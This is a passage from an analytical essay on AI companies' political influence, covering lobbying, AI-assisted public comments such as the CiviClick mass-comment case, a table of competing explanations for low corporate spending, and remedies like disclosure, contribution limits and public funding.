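But companies also depend on governments, which can choose which ones to protect. Culpepper's 2021 article describes how Hungary's government protected the German carmakers its economy relied on but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic even though the company was one of the country's leading AI developers. Several companies also sell similar AI models, so a government may depend heavily on the industry without depending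 much on any one firm.

Officials' need for expertise is harder to avoid, and it can let companies influence policy without giving politicians anything but information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who particularly valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. AI companies hold much of the best data on AI because only they can fully test their unreleased models. The study also cites Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer officials towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

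### Whether AI makes lobbying cheaper

Much of lobbying is office work, such as reading bills, finding the clause that matters and drafting a response, and AI can now do a good deal of it. Fan and Yao used language models to extract individual requirements from environmental rules and match public comments to them. When they checked a sample of 66 extracted requirements, 95 percent were correct. They built the system for research, but a company or a charity could use something similar to find the few lines in a 200-page rule that affect it.

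This could help small groups most. Fan and Yao found opposing comments on only 212 of 12,243 proposed requirements. They think inequality comes mainly from who has the resources to find and contest a requirement, and less from how agencies respond to those who do. Large companies already pay lawyers for this work, so they would gain less from a cheap substitute.

AI can also produce letters in bulk. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency considered rules to phase out gas appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, and Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) reports that the large number of emails had some influence.

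It is not clear that AI wrote the 20,000 comments. CiviClick's founder told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it does offer clients AI tools to personalise messages. The agency's more basic problem was whether the senders were real supporters. It contacted about 175 of them, and of the five who replied, three said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were false.

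Bulk letters probably have less influence on federal agencies than on local boards. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites earlier research that found mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules. In Fan and Yao's data, the agency revised 62 percent of the requirements that drew an opposing comment and 68 percent of those that drew a supporting one, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials do not seem to decide by counting the comments on each side. Local boards may also stop counting letters once bulk mailings become common, and then genuine letters will lose influence too.

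Tullock's contest suggests that companies would save nothing if AI made lobbying cheaper for all of them. In this model, a firm's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. If AI halves the cost of effort, each firm does twice as much for the same money, so their chances stay the same and officials have twice as much to read. Lobbying spending set a record in 2025, so AI has not visibly reduced what companies pay, although higher stakes could have raised spending enough to hide a saving.

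Officials' attention would then become the scarce resource. A congressional aide with time for ten meetings a week turns away 40 groups if 50 ask, and 490 if 500 ask. The easiest way to choose is to meet people they already know. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors would also have an advantage in getting meetings. So AI could make drafting almost free while making contributions and personal connections more valuable.

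Officials can use AI as well. Fan and Yao cite a system by Dong and colleagues that digests large volumes of comments for agencies. This should make it easier to get through the comments, but it would not give officials more hours for meetings. AI could also weaken lobbyists by giving legislators' staff another source of free research and drafting, if Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists gain influence by supplying that labour. Lobbyists would still have information from private conversations, such as how other members plan to vote.

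The air quality agency is considering a system to verify that commenters are human. That would block comments from invented supporters, but real people could still submit comments written by AI.

### What each explanation predicts for AI firms

Each explanation for low spending implies something different about what AI firms will do, and some observation could count against each of them.

| Explanation | Prediction for AI firms | What would count against it |
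|---|---|---|
| Money barely affects decisions | Firms that spend more win no more often than similar firms that spend less | Similar bills fare very differently when one side suddenly gets more money |
| Firms free-ride | Firms spend most on favours that only they would receive, and more as the industry concentrates | Firms spend as readily on shared benefits as on private ones |
| Politicians care mainly about public welfare | Firms win favours that do little net harm | Firms cheaply win a favour that does great harm |
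| Each further gain matters less to the firm | Spending grows more slowly than the stakes | Spending keeps pace with the stakes |
| Voters punish visible favours | Firms win on technical details and lose on data centres | Firms do equally well on both |
| Politicians fear money that firms have not spent | Legislators facing re-election avoid AI bills more than those retiring | Both groups treat AI bills alike |
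| Legislators undercut each other | Firms win cheaply until a rival starts bidding | Unopposed requests cost as much as contested ones |
| Lobbyists mainly help their allies | Allies work harder on AI bills, but few votes change | Allies stay just as active after the lobbyists leave |
| Giving is consumption | Donations follow executives' wealth and personal politics | Donations rise and fall with bills that affect the company |

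We would learn little from a rise in AI firms' total political spending, because their stakes, wealth and number of opponents are all growing at the same time. Comparisons between issues or between legislators would be more useful. For example, if AI firms kept losing on data centres but won most arguments over definitions, that would support the voter explanation, even if their political spending tripled.

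### Remedies

Whether proposed remedies for corporate influence would work also depends on which explanation is right. Fuller disclosure relies on voters and journalists to punish the favours it reveals. Bombardini and Trebbi would abolish the rule that lets people avoid registering if they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying. They would also require lobbyists to name the officials they contact, as the law on foreign agents already does, and companies to report all their charitable gifts. For dark money, they suggest moving oversight of politically active non-profits from the tax authority to the Federal Election Commission.

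These changes would help most with quiet issues, where a reporter who could see that a company had met the author of an amendment would know what to investigate. They would do little about threats, because a super PAC wants politicians to know how much money it has, and publishing its bank balance may make it more frightening.

Supporters of contribution limits assume that money, or the fear of it, changes what politicians do. The Campaign Legal Center wants stricter rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates, and ultimately wants to end unlimited spending. If super PACs could accept no more than $5,000 from each donor, the four people who gave Leading the Future $75 million could have given at most $20,000 in total. The limit would also restrict Public First's donors. It would require a constitutional amendment or a change of position by the Supreme Court. Lobbying and access to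 officials would continue as before, and if Chamon and Kaplan are right, recorded donations could rise while the donors' influence fell.

Public campaign funding rests on a similar assumption but adds money instead of restricting it. If the government added six dollars to every dollar from small donors, a typical $115 gift would become $805, and a candidate would need about 12,400 donors instead of 87,000 to match a $10 million attack. Taxpayers would pay about $8.6 million for that one race. Candidates would have less to fear from super PACs, but the funding wouldn't improve their knowledge of AI.

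If companies gain influence by knowing more than officials and doing work that officials lack the time to do, governments can reduce that influence by employing their own technical experts. Hillier urges citizens to press their representatives to check what lobbyists tell them, which requires staff who can do the checking. A government with its own engineers could test models itself and write its own definitions. This would be worth having even if campaign money turned out to achieve nothing. However, AI companies want to hire the same engineers, and an official who hopes to work for one of them later may be reluctant to offend it.

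Alexander's remedy was to organise donors on the other side, which assumes that money influences politics and that the problem is that only one side has it. The other side did spend more in 2026, by Gage's count. But much of its money came from an AI company with commercial interests, so candidates who relied on that money still depended on an industry donor.
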